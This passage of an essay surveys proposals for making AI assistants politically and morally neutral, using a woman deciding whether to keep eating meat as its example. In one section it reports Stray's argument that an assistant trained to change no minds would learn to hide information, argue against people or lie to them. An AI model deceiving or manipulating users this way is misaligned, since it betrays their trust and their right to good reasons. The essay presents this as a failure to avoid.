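| 18, 9, 3 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| 6, 9, 15 | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 10 | 3 | 15 |

Each rule is exactly neutral by its own standard and biased by the standards of the others, so whether equal time is more neutral than proportional time depends on which rule is used to judge them.

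Dai and Xiao are more hopeful about conflicting standards. They point out that several common measures of fairness in machine learning cannot all be satisfied exactly, except in special cases. But in tests on 18 real datasets, researchers who allowed small departures from each measure found many models that nearly satisfied them all. Dai and Xiao think neutrality can be treated similarly, and that dropping a measure for the sake of consistency would also drop the values of the people who care about it.

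How well this works depends on how far apart the standards are. Proportional time and time by strength differ by 12 minutes, so any schedule must be at least 6 minutes from one of them. The best compromise is 12, 9 and 9 minutes, which is 6 minutes from each of those standards and 2 from equal time. By either of the first two standards, that schedule would still misallocate a fifth of the conversation. If support were 40%, 30% and 30%, proportional time would be only 2 minutes from equal time, and few people would care which one the assistant followed.

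Counting viewpoints instead of minutes raises the same difficulty. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes coverage, the share of people's viewpoints that a model mentions, from validity, the share of the viewpoints it mentions that people actually hold. If people hold five views about meat and the assistant lists three of them plus one it invented, its coverage is 3/5 and its validity is 3/4. A longer list may raise coverage and lower validity. Groups may also differ on which viewpoints they consider defensible.

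The wording of the test matters too. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) used a benchmark in which an automatic judge decides whether a user would feel that a whole answer represents her view, but changed the instructions so that the judge looked for at least one perspective matching hers. A vegan could easily find her view in a balanced answer without feeling that the answer as a whole represented it. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports earlier research in which models that covered more viewpoints tended to score lower on political neutrality, so a developer who improved one score could worsen the other.

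### An assistant trained to change no minds

A designer might avoid these disputes by measuring only how the assistant changes users' opinions. If the baseline is each user's existing view, an assistant that left everyone's opinions unchanged would have a neutral effect. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, explains how a company could build one by running experiments on how conversations change people's votes, as Potter and colleagues did, and repeatedly adjusting the model to make the change smaller.

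But this training penalises every change of mind, including those that follow from good reasons. The assistant would learn to hide important information, argue against people who were changing their minds, or even lie to them. Stray compares this to a known problem in which a robot penalised for any change to its surroundings may also try to stop other people from changing them.

Suppose that hearing about crowded barns leads 30 in every 100 undecided people to give up chicken. An assistant trained for zero effect must either leave out the barns or persuade those 30 to change their minds back, whether or not it has a good reason to offer them. If the woman had already read about the barns elsewhere and was leaning towards giving up chicken, the assistant would have to talk her out of it, which would be a strong form of steering.

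This is a convincing argument against zero influence as a training target. The measurement is still useful, because a large shift in opinion gives researchers a reason to look at what caused it. Stray thinks a shift is legitimate if better arguments caused it, and unacceptable if the chatbot manipulated people, for instance by omitting key information or perspectives. But people disagree about which perspectives are key, so the problem of choosing what to include remains.

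### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposes asking people on each side of a controversial question to judge the assistant's answer. The assistant should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on every side. This resembles having opponents sign off on a briefing, except that ordinary people do the judging and nobody has a veto.

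Suppose meat-eaters and vegetarians each rate four drafts of an answer.

| Draft | Meat-eaters who approve | Vegetarians who approve |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% |
| B | 60% | 60% |
| C | 40% | 40% |
| D | 70% | 55% |

Both sides approve of draft C equally, but both approve of B more. The three drafts other than C are on the Pareto frontier, which means that no draft gets more approval than any of them from one side without getting less from the other. The rule is to choose whichever of these has the smallest gap in approval between the sides, which is B. A designer who wanted the highest average approval would choose D instead.

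In the formal version, if *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' approval, the best answer is the one on the frontier that makes |*s*₁ − *s*₂| smallest. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, point out that the frontier slopes downwards, because gaining approval from one side means losing it from the other. So if small changes of wording change approval only slightly, and each side has some answer it likes better than the other side does, exactly one point on the frontier has equal approval from both sides. Once somebody has fixed the sides and the survey question, neutrality is therefore a definite target, and we can measure how far an answer is from it.

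The researchers tested the idea with 7,434 Americans and 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. They took 200 questions from Reddit, some calm and some angry, and collected eight answers to each. Five were the ordinary replies of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama models. GPT wrote the other three, one for each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each. Participants gave their own position on an issue and then rated an answer without knowing which model wrote it. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

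The balanced answer scored 0.68 on average with people on the more conservative side and 0.69 with those on the more liberal side. It came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. An answer written for one side scored about 0.75 with that side and less than 0.5 with the other, so each side approved of the balanced answer only slightly less than its own. Abortion was an exception, where conservatives' approval of the balanced answer was 26% lower than their approval of the conservative one.

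These results are encouraging for anyone who thinks that opponents can agree on a fair answer. But when people rated how fair an answer was, rather than whether they approved of it, they scored an answer on their own side about the same as the balanced one. People do not seem to notice unfairness that benefits them, so the method relies on the other side to object.

Even with a definite target, "closer" can be ambiguous. Grok's ordinary answers had an average gap of only 0.01 between the sides, while GPT's had a gap of 0.12 in favour of liberals. But GPT's answers were on the frontier for 75% of the issues and Grok's for 5%. Grok's small average also included large gaps in opposite directions, since it pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation. Whether Grok was nearer to neutral than GPT depends on how one combines the size of the gaps with the level of approval.

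Approval also differs from influence. The balanced answer might change people's views a great deal, and Stray would not object if both sides considered the presentation fair. The woman with no firm view about meat belongs to neither side, so people with settled opinions would choose the answer she reads. Their approval of a single answer is weak evidence about how to order the questions in a long conversation or when to stop.

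### Who counts as a side

In the study, Stray and colleagues used a standard survey question to give each issue two sides. On other questions, someone has to decide which positions are significant enough to include. For Stray, a view is significant, roughly, if many people hold it or if it is consequential for many people. Whether to include a view can also depend on the conversation. The assistant need not defend a flat Earth whenever someone mentions the globe, but if a user believes the Earth is flat, it should perhaps present the best arguments for that view along with the opposing ones, in the hope that the opposing ones will convince her.

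Suppose the designers add hunters, who think farming is cruel but killing wild deer is fine, to the survey about meat. Only 20% of hunters approve of draft B, while another draft gets 55% from meat-eaters, 55% from vegetarians and 50% from hunters. B wins if the survey counts only meat-eaters and vegetarians, but adding hunters makes the other draft win. Equal time has a similar weakness because it also depends on how people are grouped. If the people who want to cut down on meat split into a climate group and a health group, four positions get 7.5 minutes each, and those two groups together get 15 minutes instead of 10.

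Stray and colleagues suggest a method that finds the sides in data about people's opinions. If the designers allow *k* sides, the method guarantees representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population. With three sides, the threshold is a third, so only the 60% group in the meat example is guaranteed representation. With four, the threshold is a quarter, so the 30% group is too. The 10% who would give up meat are guaranteed it only with at least ten sides. The method makes the choice of sides consistent, but the designers still have to choose *k*, and Stray thinks testing answers with more than three to five groups may be impractical.

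This way of choosing represents people rather than ideas. Chickens cannot fill in surveys, so including the case for them would depend on how many people made it. An argument that only a few people have thought of would have no claim to inclusion, however good it was.

### CONSIDER, an assistant that disagrees

Maximum equal approval aims for one answer that opponents can share, but on some questions any such answer may satisfy neither side. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype called CONSIDER that takes a different approach. It is meant for disputes over issues such as abortion or war, which persist even under good conditions for discussion, involve people's identities, and include disagreement about what counts as evidence.

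CONSIDER aims to clarify what its users value by disagreeing with them. This follows Mill, who thought that an opposing view may be right, partly right, or wrong but still able to help people understand their own. CONSIDER does not aim to move people towards the middle, because someone who goes from 7 to 4 on a scale about immigration after a short chat may have reconsidered, but may also be tired or deferring to the machine. Nor does it aim only to make a person's reasoning more consistent, as Lara's SocrAI would, since disputes over such issues are often between views that are already consistent.

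A user picks a topic from a list and narrows it to something concrete. An AI agent asks what she believes, why, and how strongly, and writes a summary that she can correct. A second agent uses the summary to write a profile of a realistic opponent, including his values and the commitments he will not give up. A third argues from that profile, asks her questions, and tries to identify whether they disagree about facts or values. At the end she receives an analysis of where they agreed and differed, how much humility she showed, and which moral concerns came up. Writing the profile before the argument starts is sensible, because a chatbot that made up its opposing position during the conversation might gradually adopt the user's assumptions.

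CONSIDER gives each user an opponent with the opposite view, so someone who opposes abortion gets an opponent who defends it. It does not try to balance each conversation. Any neutrality it has comes from applying the same rule to everyone, which is close to neutral treatment.

The rule does not determine who the opponent is. If the woman told CONSIDER that she wanted to keep eating meat, it could give her a defender of animals, a climate campaigner or a devout Jain, and each would lead her to reflect on different things. She would also have to state a belief before it could disagree with her, but she came for help because she had no settled belief. The humility score is not neutral either, since it penalizes a believer who regards a rule as beyond question. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues acknowledge that the design assumes liberal ideas about autonomy and open debate and may be counterproductive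 in other settings. They also worry that the opponents will represent a narrow range of moral outlooks, that arguing may entrench people's views, and that users may try to win rather than understand.

Sixteen experts tried it at a seminar in February 2026 and discussed its risks, but nobody has yet tested whether it clarifies anyone's values. One fairly neutral test would be to ask users to explain the opposing view before and after using it, and have people who hold that view grade the explanations. Both sides of most disputes could accept better understanding as an improvement.

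### Where reasonable standards agree

Someone could accept that there are many standards and still say that one assistant is nearer to neutral than another when it is nearer by every reasonable standard. For example, changing the schedule that gives the three positions on meat 20, 10 and 0 minutes to one that gives them 18, 9 and 3 brings it closer to equal time (from 10 minutes away to 8), proportional time (from 3 to 0) and time by strength (from 15 to 12). People who disagree about the ideal schedule can agree that leaving out a position was a fault and that correcting it was an improvement.

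Drawn as points, the three ideal schedules form a triangle. If distance is measured in a straight line, any schedule outside the triangle can move to a point on its edge that is closer to all three corners, but no schedule inside can move without getting further from at least one corner. "Nearer to neutral" therefore has a meaning that everyone can accept only outside the triangle, since inside it the phrase means nearer to somebody's preferred rule.

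This is a good reply to the claim that neutrality is incoherent, and it fits how some evaluators already work. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), experts drew up a flowchart that sorts requests by type and applies a set of editorial rules to each, with examples of answers that pass and fail. The researchers do not claim that their definitions are the only or the best ones. The flowchart ends in a yes or no verdict of "approximate neutrality" instead of a score, which suits a standard that can be used to identify faults but not to rank answers without any.

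The reply depends on which standards count as reasonable. One participant who read a balanced answer about school vouchers told Stray and colleagues that there were not two sides to consider, because the other side was wrong. Most people would say the same about slavery, and would think an answer worse if it included a case in favour. Leaving out a position is a fault only if the position deserves to be included. Adding a fourth standard that gave no time to people who would ban meat would enlarge the triangle. As people accept more standards as reasonable, fewer changes will count as improvements under all of them.

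The two conversations about meat are outside most people's triangles. One never mentioned the woman's family, and the other never mentioned animals. If the assistant had raised the missing subject in each, the vegan, the cattle farmer and her mother could all have called both conversations fairer, though they would still disagree about which subject should have come first.

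## Whose values settle what neutrality leaves open

When the vegan, the cattle farmer and the woman's mother disagree about which subject should come first, somebody's values have to decide. Thaler and Sunstein's answer was to make people better off by their own judgement, and they defended it with behavioural research. In *Libertarian paternalism, utilitarianism, and justice*, the philosopher Jamie Kelly replies that the same research fits rival answers just as well.

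### Evidence that fits any design

Kelly accepts that planners cannot avoid influencing people. But the research only describes how people respond to different layouts, so a planner who knows what every layout will do still has to rank them. Suppose a cafeteria director in Ohio can put one of two dishes at the front of the line, where many undecided customers will take it. Chilean sea bass with Californian greens is better for her customers' health, and an egg salad from a nearby farm is better for the environment. She will choose the fish if she wants to benefit her customers and the egg salad if she wants to benefit people in general, though the facts about how placement affects customers are the same either way.

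Kelly's other example is a legislator drafting a referendum on property tax. She can propose to "raise taxes by 2 percent over last year" or to "maintain the same rate of increase", and she knows the second wording will win more votes because people favour whatever sounds like the status quo. Suppose lower taxes would benefit the voters, while higher taxes would benefit the poorest citizens, most of whom do not vote. A legislator who followed Thaler and Sunstein would choose the first wording, and one who followed Rawls's theory of justice would choose the second.

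Kelly also looks for a moral argument on Thaler and Sunstein's behalf, and suggests that anyone with power over people's choices might owe it to those people to use it for their benefit. But a utilitarian would say the planner owes this to everybody, and a follower of Rawls would say she owes people justice. Thaler and Sunstein's own examples do not all benefit the chooser. They praise Schiphol airport for etching a fly into its urinals, which improves men's aim, but the main beneficiaries are presumably the cleaners.

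The same dispute arises over meat. An assistant built to Thaler and Sunstein's standard would consider chickens only as far as the woman cares about them. A utilitarian assistant would count the chickens' suffering whether she cared or not, so it might bring up farms first.

Kelly's argument supports half of the fourth premise (standard) because it explains why facts about influence cannot supply a standard of what matters. The other half is that every standard of what matters has opponents, and whether that is true depends partly on who supplies the standard.

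### The user's own values

The obvious candidate is the user, since the decision and the conscience are hers. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) argues for personalised advisers over generic ones that come with a creed, such as Calvinism or utilitarianism. A person has little reason to pick a Calvinist adviser unless she already leans towards Calvinism. Its advice will not fit her history, and if her views change, it can only keep defending Calvinism. A personalised adviser can start from whatever she values and change as she does.

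But "her values" could mean several things. The woman eats meat most days, which is some evidence of what she values. She might say that she cares about animals, and she might also wish she were the kind of person who never let her mother down. An assistant could open the conversation differently depending on whether it started from her habits, her statements or her aspirations.

Lang would base the advice on the user's aspirations. The adviser models the user as she is and the person she wants to become, then gives the advice most likely to bring her closer to being that person. In Lang's example, the user's host has generously cooked a meat dish. If she aspires to be a strict vegetarian, the adviser will probably suggest that she decline it.

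Suppose she is a lapsed vegetarian, and she replies that this ideal is not hers. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, or she may have changed her mind or be making excuses because she wants the dish. Lang calls the difficulty of telling these apart the Anchoring Problem. An adviser that "drops anchor" by holding her to her old values may trap her in a self she has outgrown, while one that "chases the horizon" by accepting whatever she says may help her abandon an ideal she still holds.

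Lang proposes that the adviser reason with her. It asks what changed and why, and expects a fuller explanation if the change is sudden, large and poorly motivated. If she feels she has betrayed herself, that suggests an excuse, but if she feels the old ideal now belongs to someone else, that suggests a real change. If the conversation settles nothing, the adviser leaves its models as they are.

This is sensible, but it will make mistakes. Suppose 100 lapsed vegetarians say they no longer care about animals, and 40 of them are making excuses. An assistant that always believes them misjudges 40 of them. One that questions them and judges correctly four times in five misjudges 20, treating 12 sincere people as excuse-makers and 8 excuse-makers as sincere. But if only 10 of the 100 are making excuses, the assistant that believes everyone makes 10 mistakes, and the one that questions them still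 makes 20.

The better policy therefore depends on how common excuses are, and also on whether it is worse to hold someone to an ideal she has given up or to let her drop one she still has. Her own values cannot settle that second question, because the dispute is about what they are. The emotional evidence can also mislead. The Jain student who has started eating meat might feel guilty for years after he has sincerely stopped believing in the rule. (Lang treats such feelings as evidence that other evidence can outweigh, and cites Huckleberry Finn, who helps a slave escape while feeling sure that he is doing wrong.)

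People outside the conversation can object too. Lang considers a committed eugenicist whose AI adviser might strengthen his resolve. Lang suggests that developers could accept this as a drawback of the technology or exclude values far outside present-day moral debate, and hopes that regular self-examination would weaken bad values anyway. Someone other than the eugenicist would have to decide which values to exclude. A defender of animals will add that what the user owes to chickens does not depend on her values.

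### The company that writes the rules

Companies already settle many of these questions, and some publish their answers in a model specification, a document that describes how a model should behave. In *What should go in a model spec?*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world should prepare for advanced AI, gives reasons for putting a rule in such a document. Publication lets outsiders compare the model's behaviour with the company's promises. An employee who discovers that the company is secretly training for something else can point to the public commitment. Publication also draws attention to the fact that the company could have chosen differently.

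That is a good case for publishing the rules, but it does not give the company any special right to write them. One reply is that a company can limit itself to rules it can defend with public reasons, which people of most worldviews would find compelling. Forethought offers this as one test among many. A rule that the model must not favour its own maker passes easily, but "begin with farms" and "begin with family" both fail. The test removes the most partisan rules but does not settle where the model should begin.

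Forethought also asks whether two people who read the document would agree on which behaviour complies with it. Readers would largely agree on how to apply a rule against helping to make weapons, but they could easily disagree about a rule that the assistant should help users reach their own conclusions. One reader might accept both conversations about meat, and another might reject both. Publishing a rule like that does little to hold a company to account for which facts its assistant selects.

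Training also makes it harder for a company to keep its values out of particular conversations. Forethought imagines a journalist who always tries to do what is best for everyone. When he covers a dispute between a company and activists, he may interview the activists for longer and give them more space, and he may be wrong about who is right. Similarly, an assistant trained to care about harm to others could favor one side when users discuss moral questions, even if its developer told it to stay neutral.

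### An assistant that labels its additions

Some of these values may be worth keeping if the assistant is open about them. In April 2026, Davidson proposed text for a model specification in Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*. Davidson imagined people asking for advice on important decisions, wrote the replies an assistant ought to give, and compared them with replies from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The work took a couple of days, and Davidson calls the conclusions very tentative.

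Under the draft, the assistant does not push users towards any view, but it may hold views about what is good for them and for society. If it thinks a user has neglected an important consideration, it can mention it. If the point lies outside her question, the assistant must say so, for example with "One thing that I'll flag separately". How readily it should raise such points depends on the stakes and how receptive the user is likely to be, and it should hold back if she would find the remark preachy.

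In one of Davidson's scenarios, an aide to an American senator asks which health bills to prioritise. The senator wants bills that can pass and will be popular in her state. The ideal reply recommends two bills on those grounds, then separately mentions that a pandemic preparedness bill is not a political winner but could matter enormously. The aide can take up or ignore the suggestion, and she knows that it was not based on her own criteria.

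The rule works less well for the woman deciding about meat. She asked whether to keep eating it, so crowded barns, her mother's roast and the price of lentils are all directly relevant. None would need a label, and the assistant could choose among them as freely as before. The rule would apply if she had asked only for a roast chicken recipe and the assistant added a sentence about how farms raise the birds.

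Even then, the assistant has to judge the stakes. If she eats 25 chickens a year for 40 years, her decision affects a thousand animals, but how much that matters depends on whether chickens matter morally. Receptiveness is also an awkward guide, because an assistant that follows it will mention barns only to people who already sympathise with animals.

The draft offers a further test for questioning how a user has framed her decision: whether she would thank the assistant "either now or in hindsight". The test protects her from pointless interruptions. But if the question led her to give up chicken, she would probably be grateful for it, partly because it changed what she cares about, and if she were never asked, she wouldn't miss it.

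The draft is still better than an assistant that slips in its opinions without saying so. With the label, the user knows whose consideration it is, so she can discount it or ask why the assistant raised it. Labeling the assistant's choice of opening question as well would help the woman more, though a notice in every conversation would soon lose its effect.

### The government as customer

Governments also have a claim to decide, because voters can remove them and companies have to obey their laws. The American government has gone furthest in defining a neutral AI. President Trump's July 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), covers language models that federal agencies buy. It requires the models to be truthful and to meet a standard of "ideological neutrality", which means being "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate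 answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

The order has a reasonable starting point. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, which people across most of the political spectrum would call inaccurate. It also leaves private use alone, on the grounds that the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI models work in the private marketplace. The government, like any large customer, may specify what it wants to buy.

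Its definition is mostly about neutral aim, since it forbids manipulation and intentional bias but doesn't cover a model's effect on people's views. It also lets a company comply with this principle by disclosing its ideological judgements, for example by publishing the model's general instructions, so a company could sell an openly slanted model.

The main objection is that the definition is not neutral itself. The order names one dogma and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among its concepts. Americans want a neutral tool for questions such as whether those concepts describe something real. According to Axios (2025), two presidential advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, designed the order. A later administration could keep the same sentence and name a different dogma.

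Later guidance softened the wording but did not remove the problem. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the White House budget director, Vought (2025), repeated the definition without "such as DEI". Vought told agencies to put both principles into new contracts and to request basic documents from sellers. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves.

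In October 2026, the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for many agencies, issued its own AI contract clause after industry complaints about earlier drafts. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause drops the ban on partisan judgements and most uses of the phrase "unbiased AI principles". Sellers must instead make "reasonable efforts" towards accurate and objective answers. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that the clause took effect on 19 October, that it overrides any conflicting policy of the seller, and that formal rulemaking will follow.

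The next day, the Pentagon told its buyers in a memo that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the memo came with templates for writing both principles into contracts.

The General Services Administration's clause also lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. A rule against unsolicited ideology favours whatever the tester regards as ordinary. Suppose a federal employee asks an assistant to plan an office lunch. Under Davidson's draft, the assistant might add a separate sentence about chicken farms, which a government tester might well mark as unsolicited and ideological. The tester would be unlikely to object if the assistant added that everyone loves a roast.

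### A public vote

A company or a government could instead ask the public, as parliaments have done with citizens' assemblies. An assistant with a large audience affects people who never chose it, and a public decision would give them a say. It would also be harder for one party or company to control.

Democratic procedures have to turn many people's views into one rule, and there may be no rule that a majority wants. For example, three groups of equal size could vote on how an assistant should open conversations about meat, and each could favor a different opening.

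| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Farms | Family | Health |
| B | Family | Health | Farms |
| C | Health | Farms | Family |

Groups A and C prefer farms to family, A and B prefer family to health, and B and C prefer health to farms, so each option loses to another by two groups to one. If the organisers hold a vote between two options and then a vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

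A clear majority would avoid such cycles. In a country where most people eat meat daily, the majority might vote to begin with family. But the liberal tradition that runs through Rawls aims in part to stop majorities from deciding what other people should think about the good life. A vote seems better suited to rules that protect everybody, such as those on correcting false claims, than to the moral content of a private conversation. It is also unclear who should vote on an assistant that people use in many countries.

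### A library of advisers

In *AI Moral Enhancement*, Volkman and Gabriels (2023) propose several AI mentors with openly different outlooks, such as a virtual Epictetus and a virtual Confucius, rather than one standard. The mentors would argue with each other and with the user, who would question them, compare them and make up her own mind.

Volkman and Gabriels begin with a dilemma for advisers meant to leave decisions to the user. An adviser that only helps people apply their existing values respects their differences but improves them little. One that promotes particular values helps people who already lean that way, but everyone else must either obey it or carry on as before. Lara's Socratic assistant is meant to avoid this dilemma by staying neutral, but Volkman and Gabriels think neutrality makes it a poor Socrates, since the real one had a point of view and was "not a neutral librarian".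 They compare moral inquiry to science, in which researchers favour their own hypotheses and rely on rivals to expose their mistakes.

Open partisanship has a practical advantage. When a mentor built on Confucian texts asks the woman about her duties to her parents, she knows why it is asking. A mentor built on utilitarian texts could ask her about chickens, and she could see the two disagree. Developers could also add mentors one at a time, so they could include a neglected tradition without redesigning the whole system.

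Volkman and Gabriels concede that a "bewildering array" of perspectives may make moral improvement harder, but they regard this as a virtue because they think philosophers ought to make things harder for us. That reasoning suits a philosophy course, whose students have chosen difficulty, but the woman has little time to cook and has to decide before Sunday. She may consult the first mentor on the list or, as Lang's point about choosing a Calvinist adviser suggests, one who already sounds right to her.

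Although Volkman and Gabriels take the librarian out of the conversation, someone still has to choose the mentors. They say that the total system approaches the neutrality of a marketplace of ideas, as an excellent librarian's collection should. But a tradition with many books is easier to turn into a mentor than one that families pass on at the table, so a mentor based on Epictetus will be available long before one who reasons like the user's mother.

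### Who chooses the chooser

People who want the user's values to settle the matter usually believe that users have a right to run their own lives, while people who prefer a public vote usually believe that those who share a society should have an equal say in what shapes it. Deciding whose values should settle the matter is therefore also a value choice, and asking who should make that choice raises the same problem again.

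Lang faces a small version of this regress in designing the personalised adviser. The adviser needs a theory of how values change so that it can tell a change of mind from an excuse. If the user could personalise that theory too and asked the adviser to replace it, the adviser would have to use the old theory to decide whether the request was sincere. If it accepted, it would discard the theory it had just relied on. Lang concludes that advisers cannot be neutral about how values change.

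If a good answer needed support that was neutral at every level, the regress would rule out every candidate. The same standard would rule out every constitution, because no country can adopt its first constitution by following that constitution's rules, yet few people conclude that all constitutions are equally good. Kelly similarly argues that choice architects are not in a special situation, because they face the same moral disagreements as legislators and everybody else. The regress is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims that their choice of chooser is neutral, but it doesn't settle which choice has the best reasons behind it.

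Some of the best reasons concern people's relationship to a decision rather than whether it favours anyone. People can regard a decision as legitimate while disagreeing with it, as most losing candidates do after a fair election. The user can consent to an assistant's outlook if she knows what it is and has a real alternative. She and others can contest a design if they can find out how it works and somebody has to answer their complaints. An assistant that opened with farms could be acceptable if it told the user so and let her change this, and if its designers answered critics. It could be more acceptable than an assistant that was closer to neutral by some measure but whose designers told nobody how it worked.

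These conditions are hard to meet. Lang points out that it is hard to forecast how an adviser will behave once it has adapted to a particular person, so the user cannot know exactly what she is consenting to. People can contest a design only if they notice its influence, which they often cannot do from within one conversation. The assistant may also shape the views she uses to judge it. After a year of conversations that began with farms, she might sincerely approve of starting there. So people who do not use the assistant, including researchers who can test it and perhaps her mother, must also be able to contest its design.

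The conditions are not neutral either. The believer who regards doubt as a temptation may not want members of his church to contest its assistant, and chickens can neither consent nor complain. Still, people with almost any values can appreciate that mistakes are easier to correct in an arrangement that people can contest. That seems a better reason to favor an arrangement than a claim that it is neutral, which tends to discourage people from looking for mistakes.

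### One adviser or many

This matters more when more people use the same assistant. In the earlier illustration, opening with farms led 40 of every 100 undecided users to eat less meat, and opening with family led 10. If one assistant advised ten million such people, its developer's choice of opening would decide whether four million or one million of them ate less meat.

Suppose that 100 assistants had 100,000 users each, and that each developer chose its opening by a separate coin toss. On average, 2.5 million people would eat less meat, and the total would usually fall within 300,000 of that. No developer could change the total by more than 30,000. Having many assistants would therefore reduce any one company's power over the whole population, and it would leave each user plenty of people who heard the other opening and could argue with her. But it would not free her from influence, because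 she would still have either a 40% or a 10% chance of changing her diet, depending on which assistant she happened to use.

This protection depends on the advisers differing from one another. If 90 of the 100 developers chose to open with farms, because they had trained on similar text or copied the market leader, 3.7 million people would eat less meat, almost as many as with a single assistant. The measured leanings of current models suggest that such similarity is common.

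Lang expects a large number of personalised assistants to avoid many of the dangers of a single central one. That is plausible where they adapt to different people. But if one company supplied them all, they would all use its theory of when a change of mind is genuine. If that theory were wrong, the assistants could hold millions of people, such as lapsed vegetarians, to ideals they had sincerely given up, even if those ideals differed from person to person.

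Variety also has drawbacks. Researchers can examine one assistant more thoroughly than a hundred, and if a company corrects a false claim about chickens in a widely used model, the correction reaches everyone who uses it. Among a hundred advisers, some will get facts wrong, and people may settle on whichever one flatters them. Volkman and Gabriels' mentors guard against this by arguing with one another in front of the user, but competing companies have no commercial reason to make their products do the same.
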